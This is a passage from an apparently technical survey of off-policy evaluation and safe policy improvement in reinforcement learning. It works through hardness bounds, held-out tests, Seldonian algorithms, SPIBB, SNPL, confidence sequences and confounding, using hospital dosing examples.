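Jiang and Xie use an environment with one state and two actions to show that this growth can be avoidable. There are about 10^15 possible sequences of 50 actions, but they all pass through the same state, so the evaluator needs only the average reward of each action. Six hundred episodes contain 30,000 decisions, or about 15,000 examples of each action. C is 1.8 for any horizon.

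If the state had to include the whole history, every trajectory would pass through states of its own. For such problems, with a reward only at the end, Jiang and Li prove that the variance of any unbiased estimate from one trajectory is at least

Σ E[ (product of the first t − 1 ratios)² × (variance of the expected outcome due to chance at step t) ], summed over t = 1 to H + 1.

The same limit applies to biased estimators when the sample is large. In the ten-decision example, the limit is about 22, which equals the variance of doubly robust estimation with a perfect model. No unbiased method can have a lower variance without assuming more about the environment. With 50 decisions, the limit is about 9 billion.

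Even a small number of states may not be enough for a useful bound, because the behaviour policy may rarely reach some of them. On the 50-step chain where a wrong move returns the learner to the start, a policy that always moves right reaches the far end in every episode, but one that chooses at random reaches it in only one episode in 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The random policy's records will therefore almost certainly be the same whether the reward at the far end is 0 or 1.

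Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar construction to study how hard it is to find a good policy from such records. They assume that someone fixes the behaviour policy before knowing anything about the environment. In the worst case, finding a policy within ε of optimal then takes at least on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

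episodes. Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best behaviour policy by this measure, and starting from a policy that is already nearly optimal doesn't remove the exponential. However, the exponent can't exceed S − 1. With two actions and five states, the exponential factor is only 2⁴ = 16, however long the horizon. The Markov property therefore helps when there are few states, or when the behaviour policy happens to visit the ones that matter.

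### A hidden state that looks well covered

In medical records, the true state is often partly hidden. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) shows that a partly hidden state can bring back the exponential growth even when the usual measures of coverage look good.

In Jajoo's example, an agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in the upper or the lower corridor. Continuing on the first step always leads to the same corridor, but the evaluator doesn't know which one. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one corridor and 3/4 in the other. The evaluation policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

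The behaviour policy takes every action at least a sixth of the time, and after the first step the agent is in each corridor at least a third of the time. But an episode provides information about where the first action leads only if the agent never passes through a gate, and the share of such episodes shrinks by a third with each added step. To estimate the value to within 1/8 with 90% probability, the evaluator needs 43 logged episodes when H = 4 and 143,982 when H = 24. Seven direct trials of the evaluation policy would be enough at either horizon.

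This happens because the behaviour policy's choices depend on its earlier actions. One could add that history to the state, but then the state "no gates so far" would be exponentially rare.

### Why linear features can't replace coverage

When there are too many states to list, evaluators rely on features to generalise from common states to rare ones. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that this can fail even when every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in d known features and the data cover all d feature directions equally. Under these assumptions, ordinary linear regression would work well if there were only one decision, but with H decisions there are environments in which any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant.

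Here is their construction with 20 features and ten steps.

1. Each step has ten ordinary states and one special state. The data contain only ordinary states.
2. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors for one action, divided by √10. Because values are linear in the features, the special state is worth √10 times as much as taking that action in an ordinary state.
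3. The same action leads from any ordinary state to the next step's special state. An error in estimating a value at one step therefore becomes √10 times as large at the step before.
4. Ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, when they pay +1 or −1. The average payment is either 0 or 0.00001.

The policy starts in the first special state. Multiplying by √10 ten times turns 0.00001 into 1, so the policy's value is either 0 or 1. To find out which, the evaluator has to detect an average payment of 0.00001 among payments of +1 and −1, which takes on the order of 10 billion samples. (The special states pay rewards too, but they never appear in the data.)

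C is infinite in this example, so the result doesn't contradict Jiang and Xie's bound. It shows that linear values and good coverage of the features are not enough to make up for missing states. Wang and colleagues point to either Bellman completeness or data that closely resemble what the evaluation policy would produce as sufficient.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a coverage measure that accounts for this kind of failure. Roughly, one fits a linear rule that predicts the next features from the current ones, applies it repeatedly from the start, and measures how well the data cover the predicted features. In the construction above, each application makes the special state's feature vector √10 times as long, so the predictions soon lie far outside the data, even though no real state has such features.

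### Is evaluation easier than optimisation?

It seems obvious that evaluating one policy should be easier than finding the best one, since evaluation needs data about only one policy. But optimisation doesn't need data about every policy either. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best possible rate for learning a near-optimal policy from a fixed dataset is

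SC*/(ε²(1 − γ)³),

up to logarithmic factors, where C* is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. This is the rate for a learner with a simulator, with C* in place of the number of actions.

Suppose doctors use doses A and B equally often and never use C. Which tasks are possible depends on how good C is.

| | Find a near-optimal policy | Evaluate "always A" | Evaluate "always C" |
|---|---|---|---|
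| C is worse than A and B | possible | possible | impossible |
| C is much better than A and B | impossible | possible | impossible |

Policies that resemble current practice are easier to evaluate, but the hospital mostly wants a bound for a policy that departs from it, which may be the one its records cover worst. In the top row, a cautious learner that avoids untried doses can find a near-optimal policy even though nobody can evaluate "always C".

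The evaluator has the advantage of knowing π_e, so the hospital can see that its records lack dose C. But it can't calculate C* without knowing which policy is optimal.

### What an evaluator can check

The most common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

The effective sample size indicates roughly how many direct trials the records are worth. It equals n if all the weights are the same and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. In Jajoo's example with 24 steps, on average only about six of the 143,982 episodes contain no gates, and all the others have a weight of zero. The effective sample size would show this problem, which the coverage measures miss.

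A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a higher one can be misleading. Slightly more than half of all samples of 600 records from the ten-decision example include no patient who received the preferred action all ten times, and their effective sample size is typically about 16. If a sample includes one such patient, whose weight is 357, the effective sample size drops to about 4. The better sample has the lower effective sample size because the calculation can't account for large weights that haven't been observed. Without that patient, the average weight is typically 0.65, but it varies so much between samples that this isn't clear evidence that large weights are missing.

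Diagnostics based on features can fail in the same way. Steier sensibly recommends checking estimates of the visit ratios and "leverage scores", which measure how unusual a feature vector is compared with the data, and advises against deploying a policy when coverage looks poor. But in Wang and colleagues' construction, the special states have the same leverage scores as the states in the data.

If coverage is poor, the hospital needs different records, not just more of them. Websites often choose a small share of actions at random to improve coverage. A hospital could instead use records from another hospital with different habits. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) studies how to buy such data for problems with one decision. Its method repeatedly buys from the source expected to reduce variance the most for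 its price. It then weights every record by the average of the sources' policies, so one source may lack some actions as long as the combined data contain them.

Suppose one hospital gives a high dose to 1% of patients and another gives it to 50%, and each supplies half of the records. For a policy that always gives the high dose, the second moment of the weights is 51 if each record's weight uses its own hospital's policy. It falls to 3.9 if the weights use the average of the two policies, which gives the high dose to 25.5% of patients. Using the average policy requires both hospitals to have the same mix of patients, and their patients to respond to the dose in the same way.

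## How can the same data choose a policy and certify it?

The bounds in the last three sections hold for an evaluation policy that the hospital chose without looking at the records. But a hospital usually wants to search its records for a better policy and then use the same records to show that the policy is better. The search undermines the bound because it tends to find policies that look good in those records by luck.

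### Why a selected policy looks better than it is

Suppose a hospital's current policy saves 72% of patients, and the hospital considers 100 new policies that would each save only 70%. It computes a 95% lower bound for each new policy and accepts any whose bound is at least 72%. If each policy has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 0.994.

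Skipping the tests and taking the policy with the highest estimate is no better. If the estimates are independent and have a standard error of 0.02, the highest of the 100 will average about 0.75, although every policy's true value is 0.70.

Direct trials needed separate patients for each policy, but with importance weights the same records can test all of them. These tests are not independent, since two policies that usually agree will tend to pass or fail together. The chance of a false pass is then probably lower than 0.994, but the hospital doesn't know by how much. The union bound holds however the tests depend on one another, and it allows each of k tests a failure probability of δ/k. In the capped bound, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2k/δ), and the number of records needed for a given margin grows in proportion to that logarithm.

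| Policies tested | Records needed at 95% confidence, relative to one policy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 4.7 |
| 9 × 10^27 (every deterministic policy with 20 states and 25 actions) | 18 |

These increases are small for so many policies, but nobody can compute 10^27 separate bounds. If a policy can give each dose any probability between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many candidates, and the union bound doesn't apply directly.

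### One test on held-out records

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues avoid the correction for testing several policies by testing only one. The user sets the baseline and δ, and the algorithm chooses the policy and tests it.

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the others in a test set.
2. For each policy under consideration, use the search set to estimate its value and to predict the lower bound that the test set would give.
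3. Among the policies that should pass, choose the one with the highest estimated value. If none should pass, choose the one with the highest predicted bound.
4. Compute this candidate's lower bound from the test set. If the bound meets the baseline, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The search can consider any number of policies, because the test set does not affect which one becomes the candidate. The probability of returning a policy below the baseline is therefore at most δ. Holding back a fifth of the data means the hospital needs 25% more records for the same margin, which is less than the increase the union bound requires for three policies. However, the hospital gets only one attempt. If the search picks a poor candidate, the algorithm returns nothing, even if a good policy was available.

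Predicting the bound in step 2 helps select a good candidate. A policy very different from current practice may have the highest estimated performance, but its importance weights may vary too much for the test set to certify it.

With few trajectories, the search can still overfit, so Thomas and colleagues also tried restricting it to mixtures of the starting policy and a new one. For example, if the new policy has a weight of 0.5 and the starting policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes that action with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the weight by cross-validation within the search set.

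Even when the guarantee holds at 95% confidence, more than 5% of the approved policies can be worse than the baseline. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals run this algorithm and that in 900 of them the candidate is worse than the baseline. Up to 45 of those candidates are expected to pass. If 45 pass, and the test also approves 40 of the 100 candidates that are better than the baseline, then 45 of the 85 approved policies are worse than what they replace. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), Haroon and Fleming note that under a similar guarantee, the error rate among approvals can exceed δ when approvals are rare.

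### How much data the held-out test needed

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm at 95% confidence, using an estimate of the starting policy's value as the baseline. In mountain car, the version with the exact capped bound never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it searched only mixtures. With 5,000 trajectories, the exact version and both approximate ones (Student's t-test and the BCa bootstrap) reached an optimal policy.

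They also ran the algorithm repeatedly in the gridworld described earlier, in mountain car, and in an advertising simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data, using each approved policy to collect the data for the next search. The bootstrap version could certify improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. After 200 trajectories in mountain car, repeated searches with the approximate versions reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 from a single search over 200 trajectories. Repetition helped because a better policy visits the states that matter for judging still better ones, which tightens the bounds.

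The algorithm approved no bad policies in the gridworld or the advertising simulator, and its error rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten trials. An algorithm with a true error rate of 20% would still make no errors in ten trials about 10% of the time.

The repeated experiments also used a shortcut. The version with a proof discards its test set after each approved policy, but the experiments kept it. An old test set helped decide which policy ran next, and so affected later candidates, so it is no longer an independent test of them. The guarantee is therefore exact only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that this effect is small compared with the benefit of a growing test set, and the low error rates support their argument.

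In either version, δ applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one error over k rounds is at most kδ (the paper gives 2δ, evidently a typo). A hospital that searches for a new policy every month at 95% confidence could have up to a 60% chance of approving at least one bad policy within a year. To keep the yearly figure at 5%, it would have to divide δ by 12.

### Letting the user define what is unacceptable

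A hospital may care about something other than the average return. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the held-out test to any constraint that a user can measure. Write D for the data, a for the learning algorithm and a(D) for the policy it returns. The user supplies δ and a function g that is positive when a policy's behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

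P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such an algorithm is called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, or quasi-Seldonian if it relies on approximations such as the t-test. It can have several constraints, each with its own δ. If the algorithm can't establish that its candidate satisfies all of them, it returns "No Solution Found".

The user doesn't need to know g for any policy in advance. In reinforcement learning, it is enough to score the harm in each recorded episode, for example 1 if a patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then uses

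g(π) = (expected harm under π) − (expected harm under the current policy).

Comparing the two policies in this way also fixes a weakness in the 2015 experiments, which treated an estimate of the current policy's value as exact.

The main reinforcement learning example was a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin the patient should inject before a meal, and each day was one episode. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, because it didn't test proposed policies for this effect. The Seldonian version never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it safely improved on the starting policy with one to five months of data. Strictly speaking, it was quasi-Seldonian because it used approximate bounds.

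The framework also covers problems without sequences of decisions, such as predicting university grades from entrance exams. On data from 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian methods kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability.

A Seldonian algorithm can only prevent harms that the user thought to measure, as its designers acknowledge. They describe the 2015 method as a special case in which the only unacceptable outcome is a lower return.

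### Keeping the current policy where records are thin

Another approach uses the reasoning behind PAC guarantees. If a hospital can bound the error of an estimated model for every policy at once, as the simulation lemma does, the bound holds for whichever policy a search picks, so the hospital doesn't have to hold back any records to certify it.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a result of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy in the estimated model is within ζ of the true optimum if every state-action pair has at least

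8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)

visits in the records, where V_max is the largest possible return. (The factor 2^S comes from a union bound over every set of possible next states.) For a 5 × 5 gridworld with 4 actions, γ = 0.95, returns between 0 and 1, and ζ = 0.1, this is about 8.2 million visits to each of the 100 pairs. One action that doctors never take is enough to violate the condition.

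Their method, SPIBB, removes the requirement for pairs that the records rarely contain. (The "bootstrapping" in its name has nothing to do with resampling.)

1. Estimate the rewards and transitions from the records.
2. Choose a threshold N. Call a state-action pair uncertain if it has fewer than N visits.
3. In each state, take every uncertain action exactly as often as the current policy does.
4. Give the remaining probability to whichever other action is best according to the model, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

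Suppose the records contain 1,000 decisions for patients in one condition, and doctors gave dose A 600 times, B 300 times and C 100 times. With a threshold of 200, C is uncertain. The new policy therefore gives C to 10% of such patients, as the doctors did, and gives the other 90% whichever of A and B the model rates higher.

R-MAX makes the same division but is optimistic about unknown pairs. SPIBB can't collect more data, so it has no reason to experiment.

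The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least the current policy's value minus

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) ) − (improvement according to the model).

The hospital chooses N, so it can compute ζ whatever data its records contain. The new policy is certifiably better if ζ is negative, but might be worse by up to ζ if ζ is positive. A higher threshold tightens the first term but also makes more pairs uncertain, and with a high enough threshold the new policy is the same as the current one.

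For a fixed V_max, the first term grows linearly with the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so the threshold needs to grow only with the square of the horizon. Laroche and colleagues contrast this with importance sampling, whose data requirement can grow exponentially.

### What threshold the guarantee requires

In the 5 × 5 gridworld, the first term is about 573/√N. With N = 200 it is about 40, although no two policies' values can differ by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 requires raising the threshold N to about 33 million. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reports that people therefore tend to set N by hand. It also gives a later formula that replaces 2^S with a polynomial in the number of states, which lowers the threshold in this example to about 18 million.

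SPIBB works much better in practice than these numbers imply. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each of their finite test environments and compared methods by their average result and the average of their worst 1% of runs. On randomly generated MDPs, SPIBB beat the existing methods on both measures. The best setting they found for the held-out test from 2015 was δ = 0.9, which allows a 90% chance of returning a worse policy. Presumably the method rarely changed the policy at stricter settings. Two other methods that account for errors in the model relied on a safety test that failed every time, so Laroche and colleagues reported the performance of the policies that had failed it.

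A variant of the method may take uncertain actions less often than the current policy, but never more often. In the example, it could stop giving dose C if C looked bad. This variant has no safety guarantee, yet it was even safer than the original in the experiments and performed better in most of them. Good results in these experiments are therefore not evidence that a method has a guarantee, or that its guarantee is tight.

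Engelen and colleagues' method needs less data because it uses known structure. In a slippery gridworld, for example, a robot may slip with the same unknown probability on every square. If 100 state-action pairs share that probability and each has been visited ten times, the data contain 1,000 observations of whether the robot slips. The method adds up these visits before comparing the total with the threshold. It requires knowing which transitions share a probability, but not what the probability is.

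They also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently. Such an action can't be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so they can rule it out without data.

Both ideas were tested on five environments, with 1,024 sets of random data for each. Pooling visits reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in a gridworld and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced the data needed by up to a factor of 100 in the environments where it applied. A more exact way of finding removable actions was impractical because one solver took six hours to decide about a single state-action pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

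These savings are in how quickly the policy improves at a fixed threshold, usually 200, where the guarantees are very loose. In Taxi, where a driver picks up and delivers passengers, the permitted loss was about 2,895, while delivering a passenger earns 20 points in the original version of the task. Some runs ended with a policy worse than the starting one, and pooling made these losses larger because one wrong estimate affects many pairs. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the permitted amount, but a limit as high as 2,895 barely tests the guarantees. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors made the losses smaller.

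*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces SPIBB's all-or-nothing threshold with a limit on how far the new policy may move from the baseline, and this limit is tighter where the model is less certain. The new policy can then make small changes even to rare actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves a guarantee relative to the true baseline when the algorithm has only an estimate of it, as in a hospital, where nobody knows the doctors' exact policy.

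SPIBB also assumes that the current policy is acceptable, since it copies that policy where there are few records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a separate protection. The method uses the same records to compute a range for every transition probability, then calculates each action's worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state before the goal. It forbids actions for which this chance is too high. The user has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On four benchmarks, this protection usually improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

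### Testing policies in a fixed order

A hospital can sometimes test many policies without splitting δ among them. It puts the policies in order before looking at the test records, tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It then uses the last policy that passed.

For example, the hospital could test mixtures that follow a new policy 10% of the time, then 20%, and so on. Suppose the 40% mixture is the first that is really worse than the baseline. The hospital can only make a mistake if this mixture passes, which has a probability of at most δ. If it fails, testing stops before the hospital reaches any other bad mixture. The weakness is that one unlucky failure early in the order ends the procedure.

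Haroon and Fleming use this method to certify a set of training data for simulated robots. They rank recorded trajectories by how safe they look, label 200 of them as safe or unsafe, and test progressively less selective cut-offs. If a cut-off passes, the certificate guarantees with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe. On 11 of 15 tasks, no cut-off passed, so no certificate was issued. In the experiments, policies that imitated the selected trajectories stayed within their safety budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this because it covers only the training data.

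### Using every record for both search and test

Holding out data works badly when differences between policies are small compared with the noise, because the policy that looks best in one half of the records may look ordinary in the other half. For problems with one decision per person, *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the records both to choose a policy and to certify it. The method relies on the idea that a search can't have overfitted the noise in its data too much if changing any one record would hardly affect its choice.

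A randomised search is ε-stable if replacing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The definition comes from differential privacy, which uses it to limit how much an analysis reveals about any one person. A bound computed from the same records the search used is still valid if the search is ε-stable and the evaluator uses a smaller δ.

1. Compute a lower bound for each policy, covering every outcome that must not get worse.
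2. Add random noise to each bound and to the passing mark, and keep up to ten policies that pass.
3. Without noise, recompute the bounds for those policies from the same records, using the smaller δ and a union bound over ten policies.
4. Among the policies that still pass, return the one with the best estimated result. If there are none, keep the current policy.

The SNPL experiments used data from a technology company's randomised trial of text messages, with 2,949 candidate policies. A policy had to improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. With ε set to 0.1/√n, the allowed error fell only from 10% to about 8%. SNPL corrects for ten policies instead of 2,949, so the logarithm in its bound is about half as large and it needs about half as many records for the same margin.

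With exact bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of simulations, while the held-out tests and the full union bound returned one in at most 34%. SNPL never returned an unacceptable policy. With approximate bounds and 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies returned by one of the held-out tests were unacceptable.

The noise in step 2 may not work as Cho and colleagues intend. Their formulas give it a scale of at least 29 with 12,000 records, although the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the experiments used those formulas, the search chose its ten policies almost at random, and most of the gain came from having fewer policies to test. The guarantee would be unaffected, but a hospital could then get a similar benefit by choosing ten sensible policies before looking at its records.

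The results on artificial data fit this explanation. The differences between policies were clearer there, which would have helped an effective search, but SNPL returned a new policy only about 20% of the time, whether it had 500, 1,000 or 2,500 candidates. The union bound over all the candidates succeeded in 54% to 63% of runs.

### Checking the bound as records arrive

So far the hospital has had a fixed set of records. If new ones arrive every day, it will want to stop as soon as it has enough evidence, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together:

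P(the true value is between L_t and U_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

With a confidence sequence, the hospital can check the interval after every patient and stop whenever it likes. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) constructs these sequences for logged data, and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith and colleagues, 2022) develops them further. Both papers are limited to contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision per person. The policy that generates the data may change as it learns, as long as its action probabilities are known.

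A confidence sequence gives a wider interval than a bound planned for a single sample size. Suppose doctors give a high dose to a random half of their patients, and the hospital is evaluating a policy of giving it to everyone, under which 80% would survive. After 10,000 patients, the main term in the confidence sequence's half-width is 0.041, compared with 0.027 for an empirical Bernstein bound planned for exactly that many. A union bound over about 145 planned checks would be as wide as the sequence, so the union bound is the better choice for a team that intends to check only three or four times. The relative difference between the sequence and the single-check bound grows very slowly with time, because the sequence's formula depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the accumulated variance.

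*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses these sequences to choose among m policies. Each policy gets its own sequence with a failure probability of δ/m. The evaluator drops a policy as soon as its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator never drops the best policy, no matter how often they check the bounds. The evaluator can stop if only one policy remains.

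In simulations with ten policies, Molitor compared continuous checking with a study whose size was fixed in advance. Continuous checking needed a sample about 20% smaller when the gap between the best two policies was 25% larger than assumed in planning, and 60% to 80% smaller when the gap was two to three times as large as assumed. It has this advantage because the gap is unknown beforehand. Someone who knew the gap could plan a smaller fixed study and avoid the wider intervals that continuous checking requires.

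Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared seven ways of discouraging people from sharing misinformation with doing nothing. The method ruled out two of them, a training video and a set of fact-checking tips, after about 1,000 users. It ruled out doing nothing after about 13,000, so by then at least one intervention was certifiably better. Three interventions remained at the end, so the experiment did not identify a single best policy.

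One could apply a confidence sequence to longer problems by treating each patient's whole trajectory as a single decision, but the variance of the importance weights could then grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it requires | When there is no new policy | What it promises, with probability at least 1 − δ | Decisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
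| Union bound | A finite list of policies, known π_b | No policy passes its stricter test | No unacceptable policy passes | Any number |
| Held-out test, including Seldonian algorithms | Enough records to search and test separately, known π_b | The one candidate fails | The algorithm doesn't return an unacceptable policy | Any number |
| Fixed order | An order chosen before testing | The first policy fails | The procedure doesn't return an unacceptable policy | Any number |
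| SPIBB | A finite list of states, the Markov property, the current policy or an estimate of it | Every alternative is uncertain, or the current policy already looks best | The new policy is at most ζ worse than the current one | Any number |
| SNPL | A finite list of policies, known π_b | None of the ten selected policies passes | The new policy satisfies every constraint | One |
| Confidence sequences | Known π_b, policy values that stay constant over time | The intervals still overlap | Every interval is correct at every check | One |

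In this table, SPIBB is the only method that can return a new policy without evidence that it meets the baseline. This explains much of why it performs well on average with little data. The others often return nothing, and the hospital can't tell whether its candidate was poor or it had too few records.

A hospital with long treatment episodes can combine SPIBB with a held-out test. Thomas and colleagues point out that any algorithm that learns from fixed data can supply the candidate policy. If SPIBB supplies it, the importance weights will often be moderate, because the new policy copies the current one where there are few records, and the ratio for a copied action is 1. Since the guarantee would come from the held-out test, the hospital could use a threshold of 20 or 200 in the search without theoretical justification.

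## What can make a correct bound misleading after deployment?

When a policy passes one of these tests, its bound is correct with 95% confidence if the bound's assumptions hold, but it covers only the policy's average return under the conditions that produced the records. The bound can mislead the hospital if those conditions change, if the chart omits something that influenced the doctors, if the estimates of the doctors' action probabilities are wrong, or if the return ignores something that matters to patients. Missing coverage usually makes a capped bound too low, but these problems can make it too high, and more records often won't fix them.

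### The environment changes after logging

Suppose a hospital uses two years of records to bound the survival rate under a new policy. Over those two years, an infection was becoming resistant to antibiotics, so the survival rate under the policy would have fallen steadily from 80% to 70%. With enough records, the lower bound will be close to the two-year average of 75%. The bound is correct for that average, but only 70% of patients would now survive under the policy.

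*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) offers separate remedies for abrupt and gradual change. For an abrupt change, the user chooses a number ε and assumes the chance of a return at or below any given level will change by at most ε. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the lower bound on the mean then falls by at most ε. With ε = 0.05, a bound of 0.76 becomes 0.71. The user can't tell from the old records how large a future change will be, so they have to justify ε in some other way, for instance from how much results differ between hospitals.

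When conditions change gradually, one method is to fit a trend. Each weighted record gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the policy's performance at the time of the record, so a regression on time can forecast performance in the next episode. This method was tested on a simulated recommendation system in which the appeal of five items changed over 1,000 episodes. A random policy supplied the data, and the evaluation policy was nearly optimal for episode 1,001. The ordinary bounds failed when the items' appeal was changing. The trend-based bounds were more accurate, but they are approximate and became wider as the changes became larger. They also assume that the trend continues, so they would not account for a new epidemic.

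### Hidden factors that influenced the doctors

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. The doctors can see this, but the chart doesn't record it.

| | Share who receive the high dose | Survival with the low dose | Survival with the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Severely ill | 90% | 40% | 50% |

The high dose is better for everyone. But in the records, 85% of low-dose patients survive and only 54.5% of high-dose patients do, because the doctors mostly give the high dose to the severely ill. A policy of always giving the low dose therefore appears to have a value of 0.85, when its true value is 0.65. The current policy saves about 70% of patients, so the hospital would certify the low-dose policy as an improvement even though it would lower survival. More records would make the hospital more confident in this conclusion without correcting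 the error.

Importance weights don't correct this because they are calculated as if the doctors chose doses using only the chart. Based on the chart alone, each dose has a probability of 0.5, so every low-dose patient gets a weight of 2. The correct weights are 10 for a severely ill patient, who had a 10% chance of the low dose, and 1.1 for a mildly ill one. Those weights give the right answer, 0.65.

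Chandak and colleagues prove that their estimates need no further correction if software made the decisions and logged the probabilities it used, even if the evaluator can't see the hidden factor. For example, the hidden factor could be applicants' race or gender, which a lender's old software may have used but a new policy is not allowed to use. A hospital without such logs has to ask whether its records contain everything that influenced its doctors. This is the first question in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which gives a patient's heart condition and the previous 24 hours as examples of what a decision about vasopressors depends on. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can verify that the records are this complete, so people who know the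 disease have to judge it.

### Bounds that allow some hidden influence

An evaluator who can't rule out hidden factors can instead state how strong they might be. Let Λ be the largest amount by which a hidden factor could multiply or divide the chart-based odds of a dose, so that Λ = 1 means no hidden influence. In the example, the chart gives even odds, so Λ = 2 allows the true probability of the low dose to be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and a low-dose patient's weight to be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

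The evaluator looks for the weights within this range that give the policy the lowest value, while still averaging 1 over all patients. In the records, 7.5% of all patients received the low dose and died. If each of them had a weight of 3, the death rate under the new policy would be 22.5%, so its value could be as low as 0.775. The evaluator finds the highest possible value in the same way.

| Λ | Possible values of "always low dose" |
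|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.47 to 0.92 |

These ranges ignore sampling error, which would widen them further. More records would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the ranges themselves. The apparent improvement over the current policy disappears when Λ is about 3, and the hospital can ask its doctors whether an influence that strong is plausible. In this example the true influence is even stronger, with a Λ of 9.

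*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) addresses the problem for sequences of decisions, where even a weak hidden influence can matter a lot. With even odds and Λ = 1.5, the correct ratio for one decision is between 0.83 and 1.25 times the apparent one. After ten decisions, the correct weight could be from 0.16 to 9.3 times the apparent one, and the resulting bound may be useless. But if the hidden factor could have influenced only one of the ten decisions, the range is still 0.83 to 1.25.

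### Estimated behaviour probabilities

Even if the chart is complete, the hospital's estimates of its doctors' action probabilities may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, describes the quality of off-policy evaluation as critically dependent on the precision of these estimates. Suppose the doctors choose an action half the time, but the hospital's estimate is 0.45. The ratio for that action is then 11% too large. If a patient receives the action at all ten decisions, the weight is nearly three times what it should be. If such patients tend to survive, the bound may be too high.

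The average weight can reveal some of these errors. In the earlier example with two actions and ten decisions, this mistake would raise the expected average from 1 to about 2.4. But an error that inflates some weights and deflates others can leave the average at 1, so the hospital should also check the probabilities directly. Among decisions to which it assigned a 30% chance of a high dose, about 30% should have been high doses, both overall and within groups such as the elderly. Refitting the probabilities in every bootstrap resample accounts for noise in them, but not for a model of the wrong form. Methods that don't use π_b, such as the kernel Bellman interval, avoid the problem.

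### A return that leaves out what matters

Suppose two policies each save 80% of patients, but one leaves a third of the survivors dependent on dialysis. If the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the two policies have the same value, and no bound on that value can distinguish between them.

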